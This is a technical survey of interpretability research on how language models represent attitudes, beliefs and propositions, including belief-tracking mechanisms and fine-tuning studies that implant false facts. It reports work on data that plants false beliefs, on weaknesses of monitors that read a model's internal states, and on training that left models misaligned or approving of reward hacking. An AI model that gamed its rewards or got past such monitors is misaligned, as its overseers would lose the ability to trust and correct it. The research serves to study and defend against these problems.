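A truth probe's readings can change when a model plays a role, so a reading of "true" may reflect a character's view. To interpret the reading, we need to know what attitude the text expresses, whose attitude it is, and what each person in the text believes. For example, "The doctor complained that the nurse had left" expresses a negative attitude. The complaint is the doctor's, and the doctor believes that the nurse left, but the author may not agree. Researchers have mostly studied these three things in separate experiments.

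### Sentiment and its reversal

Approval and disapproval are the simplest attitudes to look for. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text in a range of models, and that the models use it. But a sentence can be positive about one thing and negative about another, as in "The doctor was kind but the nurse was rude", so one score for the whole sentence wouldn't show who was kind.

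Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, studied how models reverse a sentence's sentiment while keeping its content. They gave GPT-2 prompts like "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is" and measured how strongly it preferred "bad" to "good" as the next word. They found two competing mechanisms:

- **Preservation.** Two attention heads in layer 10 copy information from "good" to the last position, which pushes the model to repeat the word.
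- **Transformation.** A head in layer 7 carries the label "Negative" to the last position, and MLPs in layers 8 and 9 help to produce a word that fits it.

Small Pythia and Llama models showed the same competition, but their attention heads did more of the transformation. The researchers then had GPT-2 rewrite whole sentences from film reviews while they amplified what the layer-7 head reads from the label. The share of rewritten sentences with the opposite sentiment rose from under 50% to over 90%, while the amount of editing changed by less than 10%.

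The study also used prompts that end in "This movie is not", where "good" becomes the right answer. Most of the heads' effects then reversed, and the copying heads helped. A model could therefore produce "not good" by copying "good" after the "not" in the prompt, without working out the sentiment of the phrase. The prompt also states the required sentiment in a label. The study shows how a small model chooses a word with a given tone, but gives little evidence of whether the model represents anyone as disliking the film.

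### Political leaning

A political opinion seems closer to an attitude towards a proposition. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three 7-billion-parameter models to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They recorded the output of every attention head just before the statement began. For each head, they fitted a linear probe to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on voting records and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

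Probes on the best head in each model gave predictions with a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores of politicians left out of the fitting. Averaging the 32 best heads gave 0.864 to 0.885. Much of this correlation could come from distinguishing the parties. If two parties are equal in size and their scores don't overlap, a probe that separates them perfectly but orders the members within each party at random has a rank correlation of 0.75. The probes therefore seem to capture some information about who is more moderate within each party, but less than the correlations suggest.

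Without retraining, the same probes also predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so they were detecting something more general than facts about Congress.

Kim and colleagues then steered the most predictive heads along the probes' weight vectors while the models wrote about nine political issues. They had another language model rate the slant of each text, after checking that its ratings agreed closely with those of a politically mixed group of people. The steering ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and its correlation with the rated slant was 0.61 for Llama-2-7B and about 0.4 for the other two models. The effect was strongest for immigration and abortion, and weaker for free speech and trust in science.

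Since the same vectors shift opinions on so many issues, they seem to encode a general political leaning. Representing an attitude to one proposition, such as that the country should admit more immigrants, would require something more specific. Hu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single liberal–conservative axis can also mix up different concepts, so they probe several dimensions.

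It is also unclear whose opinion the probes detect. Kim and colleagues applied one of them word by word to essays that a model had written. In an essay on immigration, the probe gave liberal readings where the text reported supporters' arguments and conservative readings where it reported opponents' arguments. The probe seems to detect the opinion under discussion, whoever holds it, since an essay can report both sides without adopting either. A monitor that used it could therefore mistake a summary of an extreme view for agreement with it. Kim and colleagues instead describe the readings as the slant that the model implicitly adopts, but they used the essays only as illustrations and left a systematic test for later work.

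### Attitudes to particular claims

Better evidence of attitudes to specific claims comes from models that play a political character. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and reported their main results for Llama 3.1 8B.

The study first tested whether a persona changes how concepts relate to one another. For each of 33 contrasts, such as good–bad or liberal–conservative, it averaged the vector differences within ten pairs of opposite words, separately for each persona. It then measured where 9,493 common words fell along each contrast.

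| Instruction | Relation between the two contrasts across common words |
|---|---|
| None | Almost none (r = 0.02) |
| Respond as a helpful AI assistant | Weak, "liberal" goes with "good" (r = 0.21) |
| Respond as a liberal Democrat | Strong, "liberal" goes with "good" (r = 0.75) |
| Respond as a conservative Republican | Strong, "conservative" goes with "good" (r = 0.79) |

A persona therefore does more than add a single vector to otherwise unchanged activations. The changes also affected behaviour. When the researchers steered the model along one contrast, its ratings on other contrasts changed too. The persona's own geometry predicted these side effects better (r = 0.59 for the liberal persona and 0.74 for the conservative) than the opposite persona's geometry did (0.44 and 0.57).

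The researchers then fitted probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, with no persona, and applied them to controversial ones. A linear truth probe gave claims that liberals tend to endorse a median 86% probability of being true with no persona and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50%. The probabilities for claims that conservatives tend to endorse moved the other way. The moral judgements changed even more. For actions that conservatives tend to approve of, the median probability of being acceptable was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe.

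The scores depended on the combination of claim and persona, as an attitude to a proposition should. Changing the persona raised the scores of some claims and lowered those of others, so a general tendency to call things false can't explain the differences in scores. Tone can't explain them either, because the text of each claim stayed the same, and topic alone can't because the claims came in opposing pairs.

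However, the probes read the last token before the model's reply, where they may detect that the model is about to agree or disagree. Their accuracy on uncontroversial statements stayed high under both personas, except that a truth probe built on SAE features fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one. This is more worrying for monitoring, because a developer who checked a probe only on such statements could miss the problem and conclude that the probe works for any persona.

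### The speaker's emotions and the listener's

To identify whose attitude an activation represents, researchers have to vary two people's attitudes independently. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) did this with emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many emotions are attitudes to a proposition, such as fear that the nurse has left.

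Researchers had a model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave one vector per emotion. These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In early layers, they gave similar readings at the emotion word for "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion, but in late layers the reading for the negated version dropped almost to zero.

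For the test of ownership, they used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a random emotion for each. They calculated four sets of vectors:

| | During the human's turns | During the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Speaker | Listener |
| Assistant's emotion | Listener | Speaker |

In Sonnet 4.5, the two sets of speaker emotion vectors were very similar, and so were the two sets of listener vectors. But the speaker and listener vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. Replacing the human and the assistant with two people with generic names gave the same pattern. The model therefore has one direction for anger in whoever is speaking and another for anger in the other party, but the researchers found no significant direction specific to the Assistant's anger. These two directions resemble the separate slots for current and previous characters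 that Bogdan and Lindsey found in Qwen3-32B.

"Speaker" is only an approximate label. When a text described two people with different emotions and then referred back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in later layers, whoever was speaking. In another test, a user reported feeling great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose. Activation of the "terrified" vector rose in late layers during the user's message, although the user expressed no fear. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point.

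Researchers looked for a lasting record of a character's emotion by training a probe on dialogues that included hidden emotions and emotions irrelevant to the topic. The probe picked the right one of 15 emotions 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The language model may instead store the emotion where the text describes it and retrieve it when needed, as models seem to do with other facts.

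The best position for reading the Assistant's emotion was just before its reply. One experiment used eight user messages to which the Assistant would respond with a different emotion from the user's. Emotion readings at the colon after "Assistant" had a correlation of 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

### The Assistant's point of view

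The Assistant might still have a special status in other ways. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compared a model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It used the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. After post-training, the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the user's message. The paper describes this as the J-space acquiring the Assistant's "point of view".

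Some of the words seem to comment on the Assistant's own behaviour:

- "Fictional" appeared when the model played a character other than Claude.
- "BUT" appeared when the researchers began its reply with text that went against its preferences.
- "Damn" appeared when it failed to suppress a thought that it had been told not to have.

This is compatible with having no Assistant-specific emotion direction, because post-training could make the Assistant's reactions appear more often without giving them their own direction. The Tylenol example fits both results, since the alarm during the user's message looks like the Assistant's reaction to that message.

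A marker such as "fictional" could help a monitor separate a character's claims from the Assistant's, but the marker alone doesn't show which claims belong to the fiction. The J-lens also sometimes gives "fake" and "fictional" when a model recognises that it is being tested, so a monitor would have to distinguish a model speaking for a character from one that doubts its situation is real.

### Probes for characters' beliefs

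Psychologists test whether children understand beliefs by telling them a story in which a character misses an event. In the best-known version, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, so Sally has a false belief about where it is. A language model that represented only the marble's actual location would give the wrong answer when asked where Sally thinks it is.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) labelled each example by the protagonist's belief and by that of an all-knowing observer, the oracle. They then fitted a linear probe for each label to every attention head in a model. Probes on many heads predicted the oracle's view accurately. Linear probes could also recover the protagonist's view from some of these heads, but not from others. In certain heads, one linear classifier could distinguish all four combinations of the two labels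 reasonably well. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for models that process video.

The model's performance on questions about beliefs changed substantially after interventions on the representations that Zhu and colleagues found. The model therefore appears to use these representations, but the probes don't show how it computes who believes what.

### Lookbacks

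In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced that process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is instructed to say what one of them believes a container holds, and to answer "unknown" if that character neither filled the container nor could see it being filled.

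The researchers propose that the model answers with a general operation that they call a lookback, which has three parts:

- A **payload** is information stored at an earlier word, which the model may need later.
- An **address** is a label stored beside the payload.
- A **pointer** is a copy of the same label at a later word, where the model needs the payload.

An attention head finds the payload by matching the pointer to the address. The attention that a later position t pays to an earlier position s is proportional to

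exp[(W_Q h_t) · (W_K h_s) / √d]

where h is the activation at each position, W_Q and W_K are the head's matrices, and d is the length of the vectors they produce. If h_t contains the pointer and h_s the matching address, this number is large, and the head copies the payload from s to t. The pointer and address don't have to be identical, as long as they match after multiplication by these matrices.

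To answer what Carla believes the cup contains, the model goes through five steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.
2. At "coffee", it stores the IDs of Carla and the cup as an address. The payload is coffee's own ID, "second drink". It does the same at "beer" with the first IDs.
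3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their IDs to the last token as a pointer.
4. In the *binding lookback*, this pointer matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves the payload, "second drink".
5. In the *answer lookback*, "second drink" becomes a new pointer. It matches coffee's ID and retrieves the word "coffee".

The model thus retrieves a reference to the answer before the answer itself. To test this, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They asked the same question about both stories and copied the last token's activation from the second story into the first.

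| Layers at which they copied the activation | What it should contain | Answer about the first story |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Coffee |
| 34 to 52 | A pointer to the first drink | Beer |
| After 56 | The word "tea" | Tea |

The model answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either question, so the copied activation must have referred to the first drink without yet containing the word "tea". The answer changed as predicted in all 80 pairs of stories.

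A second experiment tested the addresses. The researchers reversed the order of the story's two sentences, so that coffee came first and beer second, and recorded the activations at both drinks. They then replaced the activations at the same words in the original story with these. In layers 33 to 38, this made the model answer with the other drink. The words hadn't changed, so the activations at the drinks must contain information about order that the model uses to find the answer.

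The ordering IDs of the characters and containers come from the words that name them, where interventions worked in layers 20 to 34. Changing the IDs there switched the answer only if the researchers also froze the activations at the words for the drinks. Otherwise, the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. Feng and Steinhardt's double swap of binding IDs had no net effect for the same reason.

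### When one character can see another

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe Bob's, Bob has a belief about the cup as well as the bottle. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, in which it creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy of the ID stays there as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. When the two match, the model retrieves information about the character Bob observed.

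In the test stories, the answer was "unknown" because one character couldn't see the other's actions. The activations used in the test came from stories where the character could see them.

| Words whose activations they replaced | Layers in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about visibility | 10 to 23 |
| The question and everything after it | After 31 |
| Both | 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement worked alone. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the pointer and the address, because replacing the activations in one place changes only one of them. The gap might also appear if the model simply copied the information gradually from one place to the other over these layers. Blocking attention between parts of the story suggested that the payload contains Carla's ordering ID, but the researchers call this speculation.

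### Binding or belief?

The ordering IDs in these stories are the same kind of tag that models use to tie Greg to Italy, so belief tracking may be largely an application of binding. This is hard to rule out because no character in the stories is ever mistaken. Each one either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. If Carla has a belief about the cup, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What is in the cup?" In stories without sentences about visibility, the model only needs to retrieve who filled which container with what, and answer "unknown" if the question pairs a character with the wrong container.

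Prakash and colleagues have preliminary evidence from BigToM, a dataset that includes false beliefs. The pointers and payloads of the answer lookback appeared at depths similar to those in the restaurant stories, and the visibility test gave a similar pattern, but the information occupied different subspaces. A probe fitted to the pointers in one kind of story might therefore fail on the other, even if the model uses the same procedure for both.

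The mechanism also has limits as a general account of language models. The researchers found it in two other models, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, but chose all three models because they were good at the task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% of questions correctly without the visibility sentences and only 31% with them. When a story had three characters, none of the three chosen models could consistently answer the questions about visibility.

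As with other facts, the model seems to work out what a character believes only when a question requires it. A probe of the activations at "Carla" could therefore detect her place in the order but not her belief.

### Reporting, supposing and wanting

Most of these experiments concern sentiment, political opinions, emotions or beliefs. They deal with some other stances only indirectly.

**Reporting and quoting.** The immigration essay suggests that a political probe can respond to opinions that the text only reports. A controlled test would compare "The nurse left" with "The doctor said that the nurse left" and "The doctor falsely said that the nurse left". All three contain the same claim, but the writer asserts it in the first, attributes it to the doctor in the second and rejects it in the third. The emotion experiments show that a model can retrieve the right person's emotion, but they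 don't test whether the model distinguishes a reported claim from the writer's own.

**Supposing.** Someone who supposes that the nurse left should draw conclusions from it without coming to believe it. Schouten and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave their models premises, but they labelled the premises as correct or incorrect rather than as suppositions. "Fictional" in the J-space is a sign of pretence during role-play, but it doesn't show whether the model keeps conclusions drawn inside the fiction separate from what it treats as true outside it.

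The closest evidence about wanting comes from the model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

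The vectors also influenced the choices. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words describing an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. This meets part of the definition of desire by its role in action, because the "blissful" vector makes the model more inclined to choose something. But the model was only stating preferences, and the same vector raised the scores of many different activities. The vector encodes how appealing something is, and the words at that position specify what the model prefers. If the text never mentioned a goal, a monitor would have no such words to read.

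## Fine-tuning experiments on what the weights keep

Most of the experiments so far studied how a model processes text in its prompt. In fine-tuning experiments, researchers train a model on documents that assert or deny a claim, then ask about the claim in a new conversation without the documents. If the model can still report who did what, or that the documents denied the claim, its weights must have stored that information. These experiments are therefore the most direct test of dispositional attitudes, which Chalmers locates in the weights.

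Most of them use fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. The usual objective is the same as in pretraining. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

so that each token becomes more likely given the tokens before it. Nothing in this formula refers to whether the document is true, or to whether the model can use its facts in a different order.

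### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the name and the description in the same order. They then asked the model about each fact in both orders.

| Order in training | Accuracy, question in the same order | Accuracy, question in the reverse order |
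|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse order, the right name was no more likely than a random one. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help. Yet GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that was in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training update is "myopic", in that learning "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but the update doesn't depend on whether the model will have to produce A from B later.

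The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real families. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know in which orders the training data stated these relationships.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that the failure is less surprising than it looks, because natural sentences are rarely reversible. That is a fair point about sentences of the form "A is B", but it doesn't apply to a film and its only director. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a more careful definition, in which a model learns that A has relation R to B and must then predict A from B and the inverse relation.

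Small models can learn how roles such as father and son are related and still show the reversal curse. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented families. After reading "A is the father of B", the best models answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly over 95% of the time. This question uses the inverse relation but still runs from A to B. Accuracy dropped sharply when the question ran from B to A, so the order of the names was the main obstacle.

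Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that transformers fail to reverse facts because they represent an entity one way when reading its name and another way when about to produce it, and may not link the two. When Wang and Sun replaced names with a single learned vector per person or thing, ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts.

Later studies confirm that models reverse facts in their prompt more reliably than facts learned through fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the Berglund dataset. The model reversed the facts almost perfectly when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but was almost always wrong after fine-tuning. It did somewhat better than chance after fine-tuning on facts from a connected hierarchy, where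 other facts could support the reversed one. The problem was largely solved when the training data also included reversals and other inferences that a model had written out in context.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) still found near 0% accuracy on reversed questions after ordinary training. Training Gemma-3 4B to restore hidden words raised accuracy to 45% on the fictional celebrities, but only if the hidden words sometimes included the entity that the reversed question asks for. Even then, the model's representation of a fact remained far from that of its reverse, and a linear probe couldn't distinguish the difference between those two representations from the difference between representations of unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored the fact and its reverse separately, rather than as one proposition it can use in both directions,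 although a nonlinear link between them remains possible.

The reversal curse therefore persists in 2026 for facts that appear in only one order in a model's training data. But these recent tests used small or older models. A large training set contains many facts in both orders, which may hide the problem in ordinary use.

### Documents that deny their own claims

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that training can lose a denial as well as order. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, a model wrote thousands of varied documents that treated it as true. Training on such documents is called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). The researchers then added several sentences before and after each document,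 warning that its content was false and that nobody should believe it.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on each claim. They measured belief with 50 questions per claim, some of which challenged the model's answer to check whether it was only repeating the documents.

| Training | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| None, but with the warned documents in the prompt | 15.3% |
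| Documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The warnings had almost no effect on what the model learned, although they mostly worked when the same documents were in its prompt. Repeating the warning around every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help either. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern.

Two changes to the documents did reduce belief in the false claims. When the warnings also included the true version of events, such as who really won the race, belief fell to 39.9%. When the negation was inside the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief fell to 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other.

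The 7% belief rate came from an invented man, Brennan Holloway, who was described as "not a dentist". The model denied that he was a dentist in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when filling in blanks. Belief dropped to 1.6% when the researchers did not train the model to predict words related to dentistry. So even when a model learns a negation, it can still associate the concepts that the negation separates.

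The effect also occurs with labels other than "false". The researchers tried four other kinds on the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, such as calling the claim fiction or giving it a 3% chance of being true. Belief rose from 12% to over 97% in every case, so the model had learned the claim without the stance expressed in the text.

### Transcripts marked as bad examples

Mayne and colleagues also trained models on conversations in which an assistant misbehaves, each with a warning not to respond this way. Qwen3-30B-A3B became misaligned at rates comparable to training without the warning, especially on questions similar to the training conversations, but some other models did not.

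The effect seems weaker here than for facts. Ivanov, a commenter in the forum discussion, puts it at roughly 20% to 80%. The forum post *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* describes a related puzzle. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that some bad behaviour is allowed, which often stops it from misbehaving later when that prompt is absent. It is odd that this works if models ignore labels on training text. One reply suggested that a label may limit how far a behaviour spreads to other situations without stopping the model from learning it. That would explain why neglect was strongest close to the training examples, but nobody in the discussion had tested it.

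### Why the warning gets lost

The training objective allows a model to ignore the warning. Suppose every document about Sheeran's medal begins with a warning. A model could learn to give "Sheeran" a probability of 0.9 as the winner only after a warning, or to give it 0.9 everywhere. The loss at that word is −log 0.9, or about 0.1, in both cases, so training on these documents doesn't favour either solution. The two solutions differ only when there is no warning, as in the researchers' questions.

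A negation inside the claim is different because the model has to predict the negation too. If it gives "did not" a probability of 0.1 after "Ed Sheeran", the loss on those words is about 2.3, and training will raise that probability.

This leaves open why models end up with the solution that ignores the warning. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to an inductive bias, a built-in tendency of training to favour some solutions over others. To test this, they trained a model on warned documents claiming that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, together with 150 questions whose answers didn't endorse the claim. The model learned to predict the documents as well as it did without the questions (the loss was 1.12 either way), but it denied the eruption in conversation. When they removed the questions and continued training on the documents, belief quickly returned. So a model can learn the documents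 without believing the claim, but ordinary training moves it away from that solution. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't explain where the bias comes from.

In a further experiment, which they left out of the paper, they put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and didn't train the model to predict that paragraph. The model's belief in the claim didn't increase at all, even though training still included whole documents about it. A plausible reason is that the model could copy the claim from the message instead of storing it in its weights.

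Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, showed that a model's weights can hold the label that marks a document as fictional. After ordinary training on documents with this label, Qwen3-8B identified their claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Penman trained small networks, called Goggles, to alter the updates that a model receives during fine-tuning, using the answers of a copy of the model that had the label in its prompt. With Goggles, the model identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time, even though the documents no longer carried the label. It also did so on subjects that the Goggles hadn't been trained on, so the obstacle is how ordinary training updates the weights.

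### Objections to negation neglect

Commenters in the forum discussion mainly questioned whether the effect extends to pretraining. One argued that if it did, models should struggle to tell that Harry Potter isn't real. The researchers replied that many documents explicitly describe Harry Potter as a character in books. They also recalled that in an unpublished test, which mixed equal numbers of documents asserting a claim and documents negating it within the sentence, belief in the more outlandish claims ended near zero. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary training data also contains the true result of the race, so a model that always predicted "Sheeran" would do badly on those texts. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one claim removes most of the pressure against such errors.

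Others suspected that the training method caused the result. The researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Changing the size of these matrices made little difference, but the researchers hadn't tried training all the weights. They also agreed that a lower learning rate, or spreading the documents through a larger and more varied dataset, might change the result.

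A more philosophical objection was that the model may be reasoning correctly, because a furious denial can be evidence for a claim. People seldom bother to deny things nobody believes. But this can't easily explain why "The following is false: X is Y" fails where "X is not Y" succeeds, since both are denials.

Retracted scientific papers might be a natural example, since they often keep their full text under a short notice. In rough early tests, a model in some cases repeated a retracted paper's conclusion but correctly reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself. The tests could not rule out that the model had also been trained on the original version without the notice.

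### How deep a trained-in belief goes

A high belief rate could mean that a model has only learned what to say. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They checked whether the model used each fact in related tasks, defended it when challenged and represented it internally like a true one. Facts implanted with SDF often passed all three tests. Putting the fact in the prompt produced similar behaviour in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged, and probes could distinguish it from genuine knowledge. Changing how credible the documents' sources seemed made little difference, which fits with models neglecting labels.

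Training instilled claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could also identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found the same contrast between prompt and weights when they applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen3-8B. The lens often returned words like "false" and "wrong" when a false fact was in the original model's prompt, but not when a model had learned that fact through SDF. A monitor that looks for signs of a model asserting something it represents as false would therefore miss falsehoods learned in training.

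Even so, a trained-in claim may not guide action as a belief should. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements like "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cards. False choices were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than after training on true statements.

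The game somewhat understates the effect, because its scoring rule corrects isolated errors. The training text also consisted of short, repetitive statements, and Slocum and colleagues found that varying the documents has little effect on how models answer direct questions about a fact but a large effect on how widely they use it. The opposite gap appeared after later training on the correct capitals, which restored the models' direct answers but not their choices in the game.

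An implanted attitude can be shallow in another way. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking, or cheating on a task's scoring, as acceptable. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. The researchers hoped the documents would keep the model from becoming misaligned in other ways once it learned to cheat, as a sentence in the training prompt calling reward hacking acceptable did. Instead, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

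### What this means for dispositional belief

A single log entry such as "believes that Sheeran won" would leave out most of this. A model can reproduce a fact in one direction but not the other, or assert a claim and rarely act on it. It seems better to treat a dispositional belief as a collection of tendencies that usually occur together in people but that training can create separately. Before attributing one to a model, researchers need to test its answers to both direct and reversed questions, its decisions and its later learning.

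This also explains how a model that understands "not" can still store a claim that its training text denies. When the text is in context, attention can combine the negation or warning with the claim as the model computes its answer. Training on the same text instead makes the claim's words easier to predict. When someone later asks about Sheeran, the model recalls the claim from its weights, but the warning isn't in the context for any negation circuit to use.

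## Decoding whole propositions with trained probes

Most probes described so far recover one part of a claim, such as who acted or whether the claim is true. Recovering the whole claim, for example LivesIn(Greg, Italy), would be more useful for monitoring. Researchers have mainly tried this on short texts about made-up people and places, because they know every fact in them and can check what a probe returns.

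### Truth values in small text worlds

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made an early attempt to decode whole propositions from the language models BART and T5 in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They used texts about two small worlds: Alchemy, where someone pours, mixes and drains coloured liquids in beakers, and TextWorld, where a player explores rooms and handles objects. They fine-tuned the models to continue these texts, froze their weights, and trained linear probes to recover the state of the world at the end of each text.

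In TextWorld, the probe labelled propositions such as *the chest contains the key* as true, false or unknown, since a player who hasn't looked in the chest can't know what it contains. It calculated a score for each label:

score(label) = pᵀ W(label) e

Here p is the model's average activation on the proposition written as a sentence, e is the model's average activation at the words for the chest and the key in the story, and W is a learned matrix. One probe could therefore check many propositions. But someone had to list them, and the game's software had to supply the correct labels for training.

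The table shows how often the probe got every proposition right about an object (or a pair of objects), and about the whole scene.

| | TextWorld, per object | TextWorld, whole scene | Alchemy, per beaker | Alchemy, whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 96.9% | 53.8% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| Probe on a model with random weights | 74.5% | 11.3% | 64.9% | 0.4% |
| Guessing the most common state | 81.8% | 1.8% | 32.4% | 0% |
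| Assuming that nothing changed | 74.1% | 9.7% | 62.7% | 0% |

The scores per object look high partly because guessing already does well. The TextWorld probe also may not have read facts from the objects they concern. When it had to read an object's state from the words for a different, randomly chosen object, its accuracy on T5 fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. In Alchemy, by contrast, reading from the wrong beaker was barely better than guessing.

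Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They combined activations from a text that ends with the first beaker empty and a text that ends with the second beaker empty. T5's next instructions were then consistent with both beakers being empty 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the unaltered activations.

### Assembling propositions from words

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) build propositions from parts instead of checking them one at a time. Their texts draw on 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 jobs, with the relations LivesIn, LikesToEat and WorksAs. This allows 60 × 71 = 4,260 propositions, but the decoder needs only 131 word directions, one for each name and attribute, and a way to match attributes to names. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 tuned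 to follow instructions.

The method starts with a probe for each category of word. The probe for countries has a direction for each country. Italy's direction, for example, is the average activation for Italy minus the average over all countries. The probe compares the activation at each token with every country's direction and returns the closest match, or nothing if no match exceeds a threshold.

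To match countries to names, the decoder relies on binding IDs, the tags that a name and its attribute share. The researchers had to find out which directions contain these tags. A classifier trained on matching pairs might have learned only the tags in its training texts, so they measured which changes affect the model's answers:

1. They gave the model texts like "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." They moved the two names' tags to the midpoint between them and did the same with the countries' tags, so the model could only guess who lived where.
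2. They pushed the activation at "Alice" by a small vector x and the activation at "Laos" by y, and pushed "Bob" and "Peru" by −x and −y.
3. They measured F(x, y), the average probability of the right answer when they asked where each person lives. With no push, F is about 0.5. If x and y work as matching tags, it rises.

Pushing only the names shouldn't help, because the countries still have identical tags. What matters is how the two pushes work together, which the second derivatives of F measure:

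H_ij = ∂²F / ∂xᵢ∂yⱼ

The researchers factorised this matrix as H = USVᵀ, which ranks the directions by their effect on binding. The top 50 of 5,120 directions form the binding subspace. Swapping two people's activations within this subspace swapped their countries in the model's answers. The swap also worked for a third person, although the researchers had calculated H only from texts about two people.

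The similarity between tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = Z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z_t

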